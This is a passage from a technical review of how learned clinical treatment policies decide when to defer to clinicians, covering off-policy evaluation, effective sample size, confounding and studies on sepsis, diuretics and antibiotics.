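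This also makes it hard to judge whether using 200 models helps. In HIV case I, the rule scored 14.79 with 200 models and 9.31 with one, which Joshi and colleagues take as evidence that the rule should allow for uncertainty about the dynamics. But the scoring model is a single best fit to the records, and 200 random draws taken together should lie closer to that fit than one draw does. In principle, a rule computed directly from the scoring model would score highest, even though it makes no allowance for uncertainty. The comparison therefore shows that one random draw is a poor basis for a rule, but not that 200 draws would beat a single best estimate for real patients.

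The rule tended to defer when treatment had failed to control the virus or drug resistance had appeared. This is encouraging, because those are sensible times to change therapy. But in case I, deferring means moving to second-line drugs, and a doctor following guidelines would also have switched then.

### Explaining the uncertainty at a handover

The uncertainty estimate that Joshi and colleagues would show the clinician at a handover also indicates where the uncertainty comes from. To calculate this, they split the variance of the final reward, r_T, using the law of total variance. If μ is a model of the patient's dynamics, then

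Var(r_T) = E_μ[Var(r_T|μ)] + Var_μ(E[r_T|μ])

The first term is the variation that would remain if the correct model were known. The second is the disagreement between models, which more records could reduce. The second term can be a small share of the total even when the models disagree enough to matter for treatment. In an invented example, the reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and two equally likely models put the chance of survival at 70 and 50 percent. The variance within the models is 0.21 and 0.25, or 0.23 on average. The variance between their predictions is 0.01, so the total is 0.24. Disagreement between the models accounts for only about 4 percent of the total variance, although their predictions differ by 20 percentage points.

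Joshi and colleagues report this split for one simulated patient in each of the first two problems, based on 10,000 simulated courses from the first deferral onward. The model accounted for 34 of the total variance of 3,418 in the diabetes test, and for 0.23 of 26.2 in the artificial problem. They conclude that more data would not help much, and that such patients may need something other than standard treatment. They give no split for HIV, but their comparison of 200 models with one suggests that model uncertainty matters most there.

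Even the figure of 34 is hard to interpret, because each model's average outcome is an estimate. If the 10,000 courses came from 100 models with 100 courses each, chance alone would produce a variance between the averages of about 1 percent of the total, which is almost exactly the reported share. The paper doesn't state how many courses each model received, so it is unclear how much of the 34 reflects real differences between the models.

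The calculation also leaves out one source of model error. Joshi and colleagues draw the parameters of the dynamics, θ, once and generate all the models from that draw. By the same law, the disagreement between models has two parts:

Var_μ(E[r_T|μ]) = E_θ[Var(E[r_T|μ] | θ)] + Var_θ(E[r_T|θ])

Fixing θ removes the second part, which measures how much the prediction changes with the parameters. That part is likely to be largest when there are few records. To extend the example, suppose one draw of the parameters gives models that predict survival chances of 68 and 72 percent, and another gives models that predict 48 and 52 percent. The variance across all four models is 0.0104, but the variance within either draw is 0.0004. A program that used only the first draw would report about 4 percent of the full variance.

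Joshi and colleagues suggest that high model uncertainty might prompt a clinician to consult several experts or try an experimental treatment. If the system understates that uncertainty, the clinician has less reason to ask for help when the records contain little data.

The label "irreducible" for the first term can also be misleading. The state in the diabetes test is only a glucose range, so the effects of a recent meal or of insulin given an hour ago count as chance. Recording meals and insulin doses would reduce the variance, even though collecting more records of the same kind would not.

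### Retrospective scores that missed the harm

The HIV tests scored policies in a model built from past records, and most research on learned treatment policies relies on past records in some form. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to health care. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data. In 43, the researchers also resampled the records into equal blocks of time, as Komorowski and colleagues did with their four-hour blocks for the AI Clinician.

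Resampling records into fixed time blocks can reverse cause and effect. For example, a nurse might measure a high glucose level at 13:00 and raise the insulin at 13:14. If the blocks run from 8:00 to 12:00 and from 12:00 to 16:00, a common method pairs the new insulin rate with the average glucose of the earlier block, so the high reading that prompted the change appears to result from it. In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70 percent of cases where an insulin change followed an abnormal reading. The typical delay after a high reading was only 14 minutes, so both events usually fell in the same block. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

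Frost and colleagues measured how resampling patient records affects treatment, using 30 virtual patients in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A program trained to 70 to 80 percent of its best performance stood in for the clinician and changed the insulin at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours. They trained three offline algorithms on the resulting records, one that copies the clinician and two that try to improve on it. Each algorithm learned from the original records and from resampled versions, and then treated six patients excluded from training.

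With the original timings, both algorithms designed to improve on the clinician did so. With the records resampled into four-hour blocks, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 percent worse than when trained on the original records. Frost and colleagues scored the policies retrospectively with fitted Q-evaluation, which uses past records to estimate the total reward a policy would earn. It was fairly accurate on the original records, but on the resampled ones it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Training and evaluation on the resampled records shared the same errors, so a dose that looked good in training because of resampling also scored well in evaluation.

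Detailed records were not enough by themselves. In another version, Frost and colleagues split each insulin decision into separate ten-minute decisions. The retrospective scores stayed reasonably accurate, but the policies did worse than those trained on the original timings. They were trained as if the dose could be corrected every ten minutes, but in use a dose could run for two hours.

The trial did not include a deferral rule, but V_wait, the value of letting the learned policy act, could have the same error. If resampling inflates the value of the learned policy's doses more than the value of the clinician's, the value gap shrinks and the system calls the clinician too rarely. The rule might still pass a retrospective test on the same blocks. The size of the effect on a ward is uncertain because the simulated clinician's decision times were random, whereas real clinicians check unstable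 patients more often. The trial also tested only algorithms that learn without a model of the dynamics, but Joshi and colleagues' rule uses one.

### A guard that calls nobody

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from sepsis records, tests a different safeguard, which discourages a policy from choosing treatments unlike those in its training data. It uses a separate simulator fitted to each patient in a public intensive-care database. Each simulator combines simple equations for the organs with a neural network that corrects them, and the policy sets the oxygen, vasopressor and fluid. Treatment decisions can be unevenly spaced in time, which avoids one of the problems that Frost and colleagues found.

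One method tested was a guarded version of conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm that assigns lower values to actions unlike those in the data. The guard measures how far each combination of state and dose lies from the centre of the training data. If that distance is more than half the largest distance in the data, the guard lowers the estimated value further, so the policy learns to avoid the combination. Distance from the centre is a crude measure of support, because if some patients received mainly fluid and others mainly vasopressor, the centre could lie between the two groups, where there are no patients. The guard also always penalises at least one combination in the data, because the limit is half the largest distance.

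The guard works only during training. The finished policy chooses every dose itself, without handing the decision to a clinician or falling back on a standard dose. Wang and colleagues adapted the guard from Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), who state in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* that theirs restricts the policy only in training. Yan and colleagues also estimate that their sepsis policy would cut deaths by 78 percent compared with clinicians. That is very hard to believe, given that large trials of fluid strategies have found no significant difference in deaths.

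Wang and colleagues trained the guarded policy on data from another simulated policy, not from clinicians, and it did not beat that policy. On ten test patients, the average SOFA score after 96 hours, where lower is better, was 5.16 under the policy that produced the data and 5.82 under the best guarded policy. Both policies were trained separately for each patient, in a simulator fitted to that patient's record, which a hospital could not do for someone who had just arrived. A single guarded policy trained on 100 other patients scored 7.06. The same conservative algorithm without the guard scored 6.98, and a standard method with no allowance for missing data scored 9.34. For new patients, the conservative algorithm therefore accounts for the improvement in SOFA scores, with no measurable benefit from the guard. The guard may still have made treatment a little safer, since blood lactate stayed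 below the danger level 90 percent of the time with it and 84 percent without it, but with ten patients this difference could easily be chance.

Wang and colleagues warn against treating the simulators as copies of real patients. A close fit to a patient's record doesn't show that the simulator responds correctly to doses the patient never received. The benchmark doesn't include a test of deferral, but the simulators could still support a useful one, in which a dose outside the guard's limit triggers a call to a simulated clinician.

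### No replication so far

Joshi and colleagues published their method in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. No one appears to have independently replicated the four tests or published a direct follow-up that tries the rule on new patients or with a stronger learned policy.

*YRC-Bench* (2025) is the closest simulation benchmark to this problem. At every step, a program decides whether to act or give control to an expert. The benchmark covers a range of tasks, and researchers can adjust the experts' skill to check whether a deferral rule still works when the expert is weak. None of the tasks are medical, and all the experts are simulated.

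*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) considers a handover in the opposite direction, in which clinicians treat the patient until a chosen time and an algorithm then takes over for good. The switch can also happen at once or never. The best time to switch can depend on the treatments clinicians would have chosen, since those choices may reflect information missing from the records. Under some conditions, this approach does better than either the clinicians or a conventional algorithm alone. A deferral rule could use the same information only if the clinician proposed a dose before the system decided whether to call, but getting that proposal would already take the clinician's time.

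## Whether hospital records can support the comparison

Hospital records show fairly directly how patients did under clinicians, but none of those patients were treated under the learned policy. When a deferral rule compares the two, most of the error therefore comes from estimating how patients would have done under the policy.

This error tends to overstate the policy's value, because a program selects the policy with the highest estimated value. An inflated V_wait leads the system to call the clinician too rarely. V_defer contains some of the same error because it also depends on the mixture policy at later steps.

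### Reweighting past patients

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from records produced under a different one. Komorowski and colleagues used a form of it called weighted importance sampling to score the AI Clinician. Each past patient i gets a weight, and the policy's estimated value is a weighted average of the patients' results:

w_i = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_0(a_t|s_t)

V = Σ_i w_i G_i / Σ_i w_i

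The product runs over every step of the patient's stay, and G_i is the patient's total reward. Suppose clinicians gave norepinephrine to one in five patients in a given state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each patient who received it then counts five times, to represent the four others who did not, and those four get a weight of zero.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would give an equally precise estimate:

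ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

If 1,000 patients have equal weights, the effective sample size is 1,000. If 28 of them have equal weights and the rest have a weight of zero, it is 28. Unequal weights among the 28 reduce it further. If 27 have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 20, it is about 5, because one patient supplies over 40 percent of the total weight.

Because weights multiply from step to step, the number of patients whose treatment matches the policy falls quickly. Suppose a policy always picks an action that clinicians choose 70 percent of the time. Over ten steps, about 28 in 1,000 patients (0.7^10) would receive the policy's action every time. If survival is around 80 percent, the estimate for those 28 has a margin of about 15 percentage points either way (two standard errors). Over the 18 four-hour steps common in sepsis studies, fewer than two patients in 1,000 would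 match the policy at every step.

Now suppose the system defers at six of the ten steps. The clinician chooses at those steps under both the old policy and the new one, so the ratio is 1 whatever the clinician did. Patients need to match at only four steps, which leaves about 240 in 1,000 (0.7^4), and the margin shrinks to about 5 points. Deferral therefore makes a policy easier to evaluate as well as safer to use. An experiment with a policy for loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, supports this.

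The gain is larger if the system defers where the policy and clinicians disagree most. If clinicians chose the policy's action only 20 percent of the time at the six deferred steps, a policy that acted at all ten steps would match about 15 patients in a million. With deferral, the policy would still match 240 in 1,000. But a large effective sample size does not in itself benefit patients, since a system that always defers keeps all 1,000 patients in the comparison without improving their care. The calculation assumes that clinicians who take over from a program treat patients as they did in the records.

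### How many patients are left

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), Sun and Tang divided the same 18,377 intensive-care stays into steps of one, two, four or eight hours and trained policies at each length. Each stay covered up to 80 hours, so the longest had 80 one-hour steps but only 10 eight-hour steps. When the main policies were tested at the step length they were trained on, their effective sample sizes, from the shortest step to the longest, were about 48, 81, 162 and 306, out of roughly 2,750 test patients. Part of this increase arose because Sun and Tang required a larger effective sample size at longer steps when selecting these policies. But effective sample sizes also rose across the whole range of candidate policies, with the maximum increasing from about 80 with one-hour steps to more than 350 with eight-hour steps.

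Longer steps merge several decisions into one, which leaves fewer chances for the policy and the clinician to disagree but adds no information about patients. Frost and colleagues found that longer steps can also reverse cause and effect. A hospital therefore can't fix its evaluation by choosing long steps.

Even with these sample sizes, Sun and Tang had to cap the largest weights and score a softened version of each policy, which followed the recommended dose 90 percent of the time and imitated clinicians the rest of the time. In effect, they evaluated a policy that defers to clinicians on a random tenth of decisions.

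None of the four policies clearly beat clinicians. Estimated survival was 95.8, 95.2, 94.9 and 94.1 percent, in order from the policy with the shortest time steps to the one with the longest. The figure for clinicians was 94.1 percent, which fell within all four confidence intervals. Sun and Tang found that policies with one-hour or two-hour steps performed best overall when trained with a fixed model of clinicians' behaviour.

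Their validation results also show how a search for the best policy can go wrong. Among the candidates, estimated survival was close to 100 percent where the effective sample size was smallest, and it declined as the sample size grew. Near-perfect estimates are unsurprising with so few patients. If 94 percent of patients survive, ten picked at random will all survive more than half the time. A researcher who chose the candidate with the highest score would therefore tend to choose one with almost no evidence behind it.

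Larger databases don't necessarily support the comparison. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for clot-preventing drugs on a registry of stroke patients. The effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894, or 0.21 percent, while a common rule of thumb is at least 10 percent. The largest single weight was close to a million billion.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to imitate clinicians' choices among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Their system draws eight candidate doses from the model and generally picks the one that a separate program, trained on outcomes, scores highest. Language models usually produce free text, which gives no probabilities to put into the formula for the weights. Pei and colleagues restrict the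 output to valid dose levels, so they can calculate the exact probability of every dose.

One study estimated that the system would score 0.214 more than clinicians on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, with a confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. If the discount is ignored, this gain would mean cutting hospital deaths from 15 percent to about 5 percent. But the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. The confidence interval looks reassuring because it treats the fitted models as correct and because the estimate relies heavily on their predictions. Other policies in the same study received impossible scores, such as 1.136 and −1.498.

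Even a simple program trained only to copy clinicians' choices had an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences from the estimated clinician policy multiplied over the stay. Handing a step to an actual clinician avoids this, since the ratio at that step is then exactly 1.

Pei and colleagues also tested the system on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, where they kept every policy closer to what clinicians did. They blended each policy with the estimated clinician policy, μ:

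π = μ + λ(q − μ)

The blend is equivalent to following the original policy, q, in a share λ of decisions and the clinician model in the rest. The researchers set λ so that, for their main policies, the effective sample size was at least a tenth of the number of patients used to choose λ. The estimated gain over clinicians fell to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The smaller gain could also reflect the different patients or the narrower choice of treatments, since this test covered only five vasopressor levels. Still, the large gain came from a test with almost no effective data, and this much better-supported test found no clear improvement.

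### Scores that put random doses ahead of clinicians

An evaluation method should at least recognise a bad policy. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position* on a public sepsis database, with policies that no one would use, such as choosing doses at random or giving everybody the maximum. They compared ten policies on nine measures, in thirteen patient groups, under three definitions of the reward and with five random seeds, making 17,550 evaluations in total.

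The table gives some of their results for one reward, which penalises death and high scores on NEWS2, a standard early-warning score based on vital signs. In the table, higher scores (closer to zero) are better. The doubly robust method starts with a model's prediction of the policy's value and uses the weighted records to correct its errors. In theory it works if either the model or the weights are right. The clinicians' score is the average of their patients' actual results.

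| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (observed) | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Program imitating clinicians | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |

Weighted importance sampling ranked random doses above clinicians and almost level with the best reinforcement learning policy. The doubly robust method ranked every policy, including giving no drugs, above clinicians, and placed maximum doses second. A deferral rule that relied on these doubly robust values would let a policy of maximum doses treat patients without consulting a clinician.

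Luo and colleagues trace part of the problem to π_0, the estimated probability of each treatment under clinicians. It appears in the denominator of the weights, so errors in it matter most for rare treatments. Estimating 69 percent instead of 70 hardly changes a weight, but estimating 1 percent instead of 2 doubles it. Luo and colleagues found that the estimates were also worst for rare treatments. Calibration, a standard correction that makes predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, made the weights even more extreme. At a step where the system defers, π_0 cancels out of the weight, so errors in it have no effect.

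The ranking of policies also depended on the reward. Deep Q-networks came first most often under the NEWS2 reward, and conservative Q-learning did under a reward for survival. Under a reward based on the SOFA score, the program that imitates clinicians came first more often than any reinforcement learning policy. A hospital could therefore change which policy looks best, and where it seems to need a clinician, by applying a different reward to the same records.

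Reinforcement learning did look useful for some patients. In a group whose risk fell quickly but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, compared with −3.41 for clinicians and −3.01 for the imitating program. But random doses also beat clinicians in this group, at −3.14. Luo and colleagues also defined the group by how the patients' risk changed over the stay, so a deferral rule couldn't use that information at the bedside.

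Researchers can avoid weights by simulating patients under the new policy. *EHR-MPC* (2026) reports both weighted and simulated scores for a sepsis policy and notes that the simulated score depends on how accurate the simulator is. Researchers can also check the weights. The weighted sample should still resemble the whole group in age, severity and other characteristics, and *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) applies such a check to sepsis treatment. The check can reveal imbalances only in recorded characteristics.

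### What clinicians saw and did not record

Unmeasured confounding occurs when a factor missing from the records influences both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state, but half have a sign, such as mottled skin, that clinicians can see but nobody writes down. A drug raises survival from 60 to 80 percent in patients with the sign and lowers it from 95 to 85 percent in the others. Clinicians give the drug to all the patients with the sign and none of the others. Survival is then 80 percent in the first half and 95 percent in the second, or 87.5 percent overall.

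In the records, 80 percent of treated patients survived, compared with 95 percent of untreated patients. A program that uses only these records therefore recommends against giving the drug to anyone.

| Policy | Survival estimated from the records | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Treat nobody | 95% | 77.5% |
| Treat everybody | 80% | 82.5% |

The estimate for treating nobody is 17.5 points too high because the untreated patients in the records were the ones who didn't need the drug. The policy therefore appears to beat clinicians by 7.5 points, when clinicians are actually 10 points better. As a result, the deferral rule lets the policy act in the state where clinicians are most needed.

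None of the usual safeguards would detect this error. The effective sample size is adequate, at 500. The records would also meet a minimum-count rule, since clinicians gave the drug 500 times and withheld it 500 times. More data would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong estimate.

Recording the sign would only partly solve the problem. The records would then show that every patient with the sign had received the drug, so the program couldn't estimate how they would do untreated. But the program could detect this lack of evidence, and a rule that counts records would not withhold the drug from those patients.

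Even with correct treatment effects, the system could fail to defer when clinicians do better. Suppose a randomised trial established that 82.5 percent of patients survive if everybody gets the drug and 77.5 percent if nobody does. The formula for V_defer treats clinicians as if they gave the drug at random half the time, so it estimates that 80 percent of their patients survive. The system would therefore treat everybody instead of deferring, although 87.5 percent of the clinicians' patients survive. To avoid this, it would have to use the clinicians' observed average as the value of deferring. This is straightforward for a single decision but harder over a whole stay, because no one has observed what happens when a clinician makes one decision and the mixture is followed afterwards.

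A program can also create confounding by discarding information that the records do contain. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If the program puts them in the same state as healthier patients, it attributes the extra deaths to the treatment and recommends less of it for everyone. Liu and colleagues found this bias against both large volumes of fluid and high doses of vasopressor.

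They addressed this by redefining the states. They used a statistical method called canonical correlation analysis to find the combinations of measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome, then grouped patients by those combinations. Before, patients in septic shock often shared a state with patients who were not in shock and received much lower vasopressor doses. Afterwards, doses within a state were much more alike, which suggests that the states captured more of what clinicians were responding to. Some differences remained, and the method can't recover anything that was never recorded.

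Even with the improved states, the estimated value of a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid did not differ significantly from that of the clinicians' policy. Minimal treatment for every septic patient can't plausibly be as good as ordinary care, so the estimates were probably still biased towards undertreatment. Liu and colleagues also reported that their program classified 69.9 percent of clinicians' actions as suboptimal with 99 percent confidence. They calculated this confidence by resampling the same records and warn that resampling can't detect bias in the data.

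### Policies trained to complement clinicians

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, train a treatment policy together with a router, which decides who handles each case. For a case with recorded features x, let d(x) be the probability of sending it to a human and C the cost of doing so. The program chooses the policy π and the router d to maximise

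Σ_i [ d(x_i)(r_i − C) + (1 − d(x_i)) × r_i × π(a_i|x_i)/π_0(a_i|x_i) ]

The formula scores a case sent to a human by the reward r_i that a human obtained in the past, minus the cost. But it scores a case that the program keeps by a reweighted reward, which is reliable only if the records contain everything that influenced both the action and the result. Gao and colleagues state this assumption and recommend a different method where it fails. In the example of the unrecorded sign, their router would compare 87.5 with 95 and keep the case.

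They tested the method by turning labelling tasks into decisions. In one data set, five people labelled sentences from biomedical journals, and each correct label earned a reward of 1. With no deduction for human help, the humans scored 250.3 on about 300 test sentences and the program alone scored 231.2. Deducting 0.1 for each sentence a human labelled reduced the humans' score to 220.3, while the jointly trained team scored 239.7, more than either alone.

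The results are less encouraging for a hospital that can't alter its approved policy. When Gao and colleagues trained the policy first and fitted the router afterwards, the humans and program together scored 231.0 at the same penalty for human help, slightly less than the program alone. Even with no penalty, they scored only 231.5, so the router failed to make use of people who were clearly better, possibly because it was fitted to the same records as the policy, which would make the policy look better than it was. On two other data sets, with simulated experts, routers fitted afterwards gave small gains.

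Two of their extensions address gaps in the records. The first covers cases in which people always chose the same action, so the records don't show how the alternative would have worked. They assume that it would have been worse. If the sign in the drug example were recorded, this assumption would correctly stop the program from withholding the drug, but it would also preserve any mistake that all clinicians make. It applies only to choices between two actions with two possible results. The second extension sends any case that looks unlike the training data to a human, whatever the case's estimated value. None of the tests involved patients.

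### Deferring on the worst case

Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, drop the assumption that the records are complete. They assume instead that missing information can shift the odds of a treatment only by a limited factor, Γ. If π_0(t|x) is the probability of treatment t estimated from the records, and π_0(t|x,y) is the true probability for patients whose outcome under t would be y, then

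1/Γ ≤ odds of π_0(t|x,y) / odds of π_0(t|x) ≤ Γ

At Γ = 1, the records are missing nothing the comparison needs. In the drug example, Γ would have to be 8. Without the drug, 200 of the 500 patients with the sign would die, as would 25 of the 500 patients without the sign. Clinicians treated those 200 and left those 25 untreated, so a patient who would die without the drug had odds of 1 to 8 of going untreated. The records alone suggest odds of 1 to 1, which are eight times as high.

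The limit on the odds gives a range for each patient's weight. If W̃ is the usual weight, 1/π_0(t|x), the true weight W lies between

1 + (W̃ − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(W̃ − 1)

The program then finds the weights in this range that make its own policy look worst. It sorts patients by outcome and gives the highest weights to the bad outcomes and the lowest to the good ones. It adjusts the policy and the router to do as well as possible under those weights, finds the worst weights for the new version, and repeats. The clinicians' results don't need this correction because they were observed.

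In the drug example, clinicians treated half the patients, so W̃ is 2. With Γ = 3, the weights can range from 1.33 to 4, and each untreated death can count three times as much as each untreated survivor. The worst-case survival for treating nobody is then 95/(95 + 3 × 5), or 86.4 percent, which is below the clinicians' 87.5 percent, so the system defers. With Γ = 2, the worst case is 90.5 percent and the system still makes the mistake. With Γ = 8, it is 70.4 percent, below the true figure of 77.5 percent. The system can therefore make the right decision without knowing Γ exactly, as long as the chosen value is high enough.

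However, a high Γ can make the system defer too often. With Γ = 3 and the same even split, a policy would need an apparent survival rate above 95.5 percent before the system chose it over clinicians who achieve 87.5 percent. Real improvements of several percentage points would go unused, and clinicians would get many unnecessary calls. Gao and Yin suggest choosing Γ from expert knowledge or estimating it from data, but ordinary records alone can't determine it, because Γ describes information that they don't contain.

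Gao and Yin prove that if the worst-case estimate shows an improvement over clinicians or a baseline policy, the improvement is real, given enough data. This holds only if the true weights lie within the assumed range. They also show that even a perfect algorithm should defer to clinicians who use unrecorded information well enough to beat the best policy based on the records, however much data it has.

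The medical test used data from the International Stroke Trial to compare aspirin alone with aspirin plus heparin. A fitted model predicted how each patient would have done on the treatment they did not receive. The three doctors were also simulated, two with little unrecorded information (Γ of about 1.1) and one with more (about 2.7). The method did best when it used the right Γ for each doctor, particularly in a version that chose which doctor to call. With Γ set too high, it did less well but still beat the baseline treatment.

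The simulation favours deferral because its doctors had hidden knowledge of which treatment would work better for the patient. Real clinicians' unrecorded impressions are sometimes wrong, and some influences on their choices, such as a shortage of beds, may be unrelated to which drug will help. Gao and Yin also used sentence-labelling data with real human answers, and created confounding by deleting selected results. Their method again gave the best results over a wide range of Γ, although the confounding did not follow the pattern that the method guards against.

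The analysis so far covers a single decision, and the uncertainty grows quickly over a hospital stay with many decisions. Suppose Γ is 2 at each of ten steps and clinicians were evenly split between two treatments every time. In the worst case, a death could count 2^10, or 1,024, times as much as a survival. A policy with an apparent survival rate of 95 percent would then have a worst-case rate of under 2 percent, and the system would always defer. If the clinician decides at six of the ten steps, missing information can distort the weights at only the other four, and the factor falls to 16. The worst-case survival rate rises to about 54 percent, but the system would still defer to almost any clinician.

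## Retrospective studies of policies that defer

Three studies of hospital records pair a treatment policy with a rule for when to defer to a clinician. One system defers where treatment seems to make little difference, another where doctors usually choose well, and a third where the estimates are uncertain. In a fourth study, run in a simulator, a program corrects the policy's doses, and the system never defers to a clinician.

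### Diuretics and states where treatment seems not to matter

Loop diuretics make the kidneys excrete more salt and water. Doctors give them to patients who are short of breath because fluid has collected in their lungs, but doctors differ on when to start and stop. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, learned a policy for this decision from 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The patients were adults who came in through the emergency department between 2015 and 2019 and needed extra oxygen within a day. The policy determines once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death.

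The researchers counted each day from 6 a.m., because doctors make most decisions on their rounds soon afterwards, and matched each day's treatment with the patient's state on the previous day. This reduces the risk of reversing cause and effect, which happened in the insulin records that Frost and colleagues resampled. But if a patient gets worse in the afternoon and receives a diuretic that evening, the program still links the drug to the previous day's measurements.

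A neural network condensed 243 recorded features into 60 states. Lee and colleagues then computed the best policy from the 2015–2018 records, with limits that steered it away from treatments clinicians rarely gave and from poorly estimated outcomes. Finally, they looked for "unimportant" states, in which neither choice should affect the outcome much, and let the policy defer to clinicians there.

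This is very different from deferring where the clinician is better. With only two choices, the value gap is

Δ(s) = [π_0(give|s) − π_tar(give|s)] × [Q(s,give) − Q(s,withhold)]

In an unimportant state the second bracket is close to zero, so the gap is too. A system that compared values and applied any penalty for deferring would let the learned policy act in such a state, whereas Lee and colleagues' system defers to the clinician. In the other states, the learned policy generally picks the treatment with the higher estimated value, so the gap can't be positive. A system that compared values using the same estimates would therefore never defer.

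Deferring in unimportant states is harmless if the estimates are right, and it can help. If a diuretic raises survival by 4 points in half the patients in a state and lowers it by 4 points in the rest, the average effect is zero, so the system defers. A doctor who can tell the two groups apart will then do better than any fixed choice. But the system doesn't check whether doctors can do this, or whether they know something useful in the states where it keeps control.

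The final policy deferred in 36 of the 60 states and agreed with the majority of clinicians in 22. In the other two, it always recommended a diuretic, although clinicians had given one only about a third of the time. On the 2019 records, which Lee and colleagues had kept for testing, the policy deferred about 59 percent of daily decisions to clinicians and would have changed about 7 percent. Half of those changes were in the two states where it always recommended a diuretic.

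| Test patients | Hospital stays | Estimated mortality, clinicians | Estimated mortality, policy | Decrease in points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,805 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.52 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| Passed through a divergent state | 2,152 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.58 (0.38 to 2.75) | 550 |

The overall result is borderline. Lee and colleagues report a P value of 0.03, but the test was one-sided and the interval still includes a very small increase in deaths. But the effective sample sizes are far higher than in most sepsis studies, so these estimates don't depend on a few heavily weighted patients.

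Multiplying the decreases by the number of stays gives about 35 fewer deaths among all patients and 34 among those who passed through a divergent state. Nearly all the estimated benefit therefore depends on two states. The patients in them were about 69 years old on average, compared with 63 overall, and had mildly impaired kidneys. Lee and colleagues suggest that the kidney problems made doctors hesitate, while high levels of BNP, a blood marker of a strained heart, indicate that these patients had excess fluid and might have benefited.

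They may be right, but doctors may also have withheld the drug from patients who looked too frail for it in ways nobody recorded. If those patients were more likely to die anyway, diuretics would look more beneficial in the records than they are. The researchers acknowledge that such confounding may remain. They found similar improvements with three other evaluation methods, which makes a calculation error less likely but doesn't rule out confounding, because all the methods use the same records. The system doesn't defer in these two states, where a clinician's unrecorded knowledge matters most.

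The result for the 2,152 stays needs extra caution because earlier treatment affects whether a patient reaches a divergent state. A hospital couldn't identify this group at admission, and the group would contain somewhat different patients under the new policy.

When Lee and colleagues repeated the work without deferral, no policy reached an effective sample size of 10 percent of the validation patients, their minimum for a usable estimate. Even with deferral, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5 percent, higher than the clinicians' 6.2 percent, when the researchers used only one split of the training data and one definition of the states. Trying several splits or several definitions lowered that estimate to between 6.0 and 6.2 percent, and doing both lowered it to the reported 5.7 percent.

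On a ward, the policy would work as an alert system and would defer by showing no alert, which takes none of the clinician's time. This is meant to avoid alert fatigue, in which doctors start to ignore alerts because so many are irrelevant. The policy disagreed with the average clinician on 21 percent of decisions, slightly less than the 23 percent on which clinicians disagreed among themselves. It comes from a single hospital and doesn't choose a dose, and Lee and colleagues consider the retrospective result only a first step towards a prospective study.

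### Antibiotics, where the laboratory tests every drug

Records of urinary infections can also include test results for antibiotics that the patient never received. A laboratory can grow the bacteria from a urine sample and test them against several antibiotics. The results take days, so the doctor has to prescribe without them, but researchers can later check which drugs the infection would have resisted.

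In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues used such results to learn when a program should prescribe and when it should leave the choice to the doctor. Their 15,806 samples came from women with uncomplicated urinary infections at two Boston hospitals. They trained the program on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested it on 3,941 from 2014 to 2016.

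The program chooses among four antibiotics. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are first-line drugs, which act on a narrow range of bacteria. Ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin are second-line drugs, which work more often but encourage resistance in the wider population when doctors overuse them. The reward for drug a is

r(a) = ωY(a) + (1 − ω)(1 − C(a))

where Y(a) is 1 if the drug works against the infection and C(a) is 1 if it is a second-line drug. At ω = 0.92, the setting in the deferral experiment, a first-line drug that works earns 1 and a second-line drug that works earns 0.92. A first-line drug that fails earns 0.08, and a second-line drug that fails earns nothing.

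Deferral is simply a fifth action. Its reward is that of the doctor's own prescription plus a fixed bonus:

r(defer) = r(doctor's choice) + λ

The bonus λ is a deferral cost with the sign reversed, because this program recommends a treatment only if its predicted outcome is better than the doctor's by more than λ. The reversal makes sense because the doctor is already seeing the patient, so only a recommendation interrupts their work.

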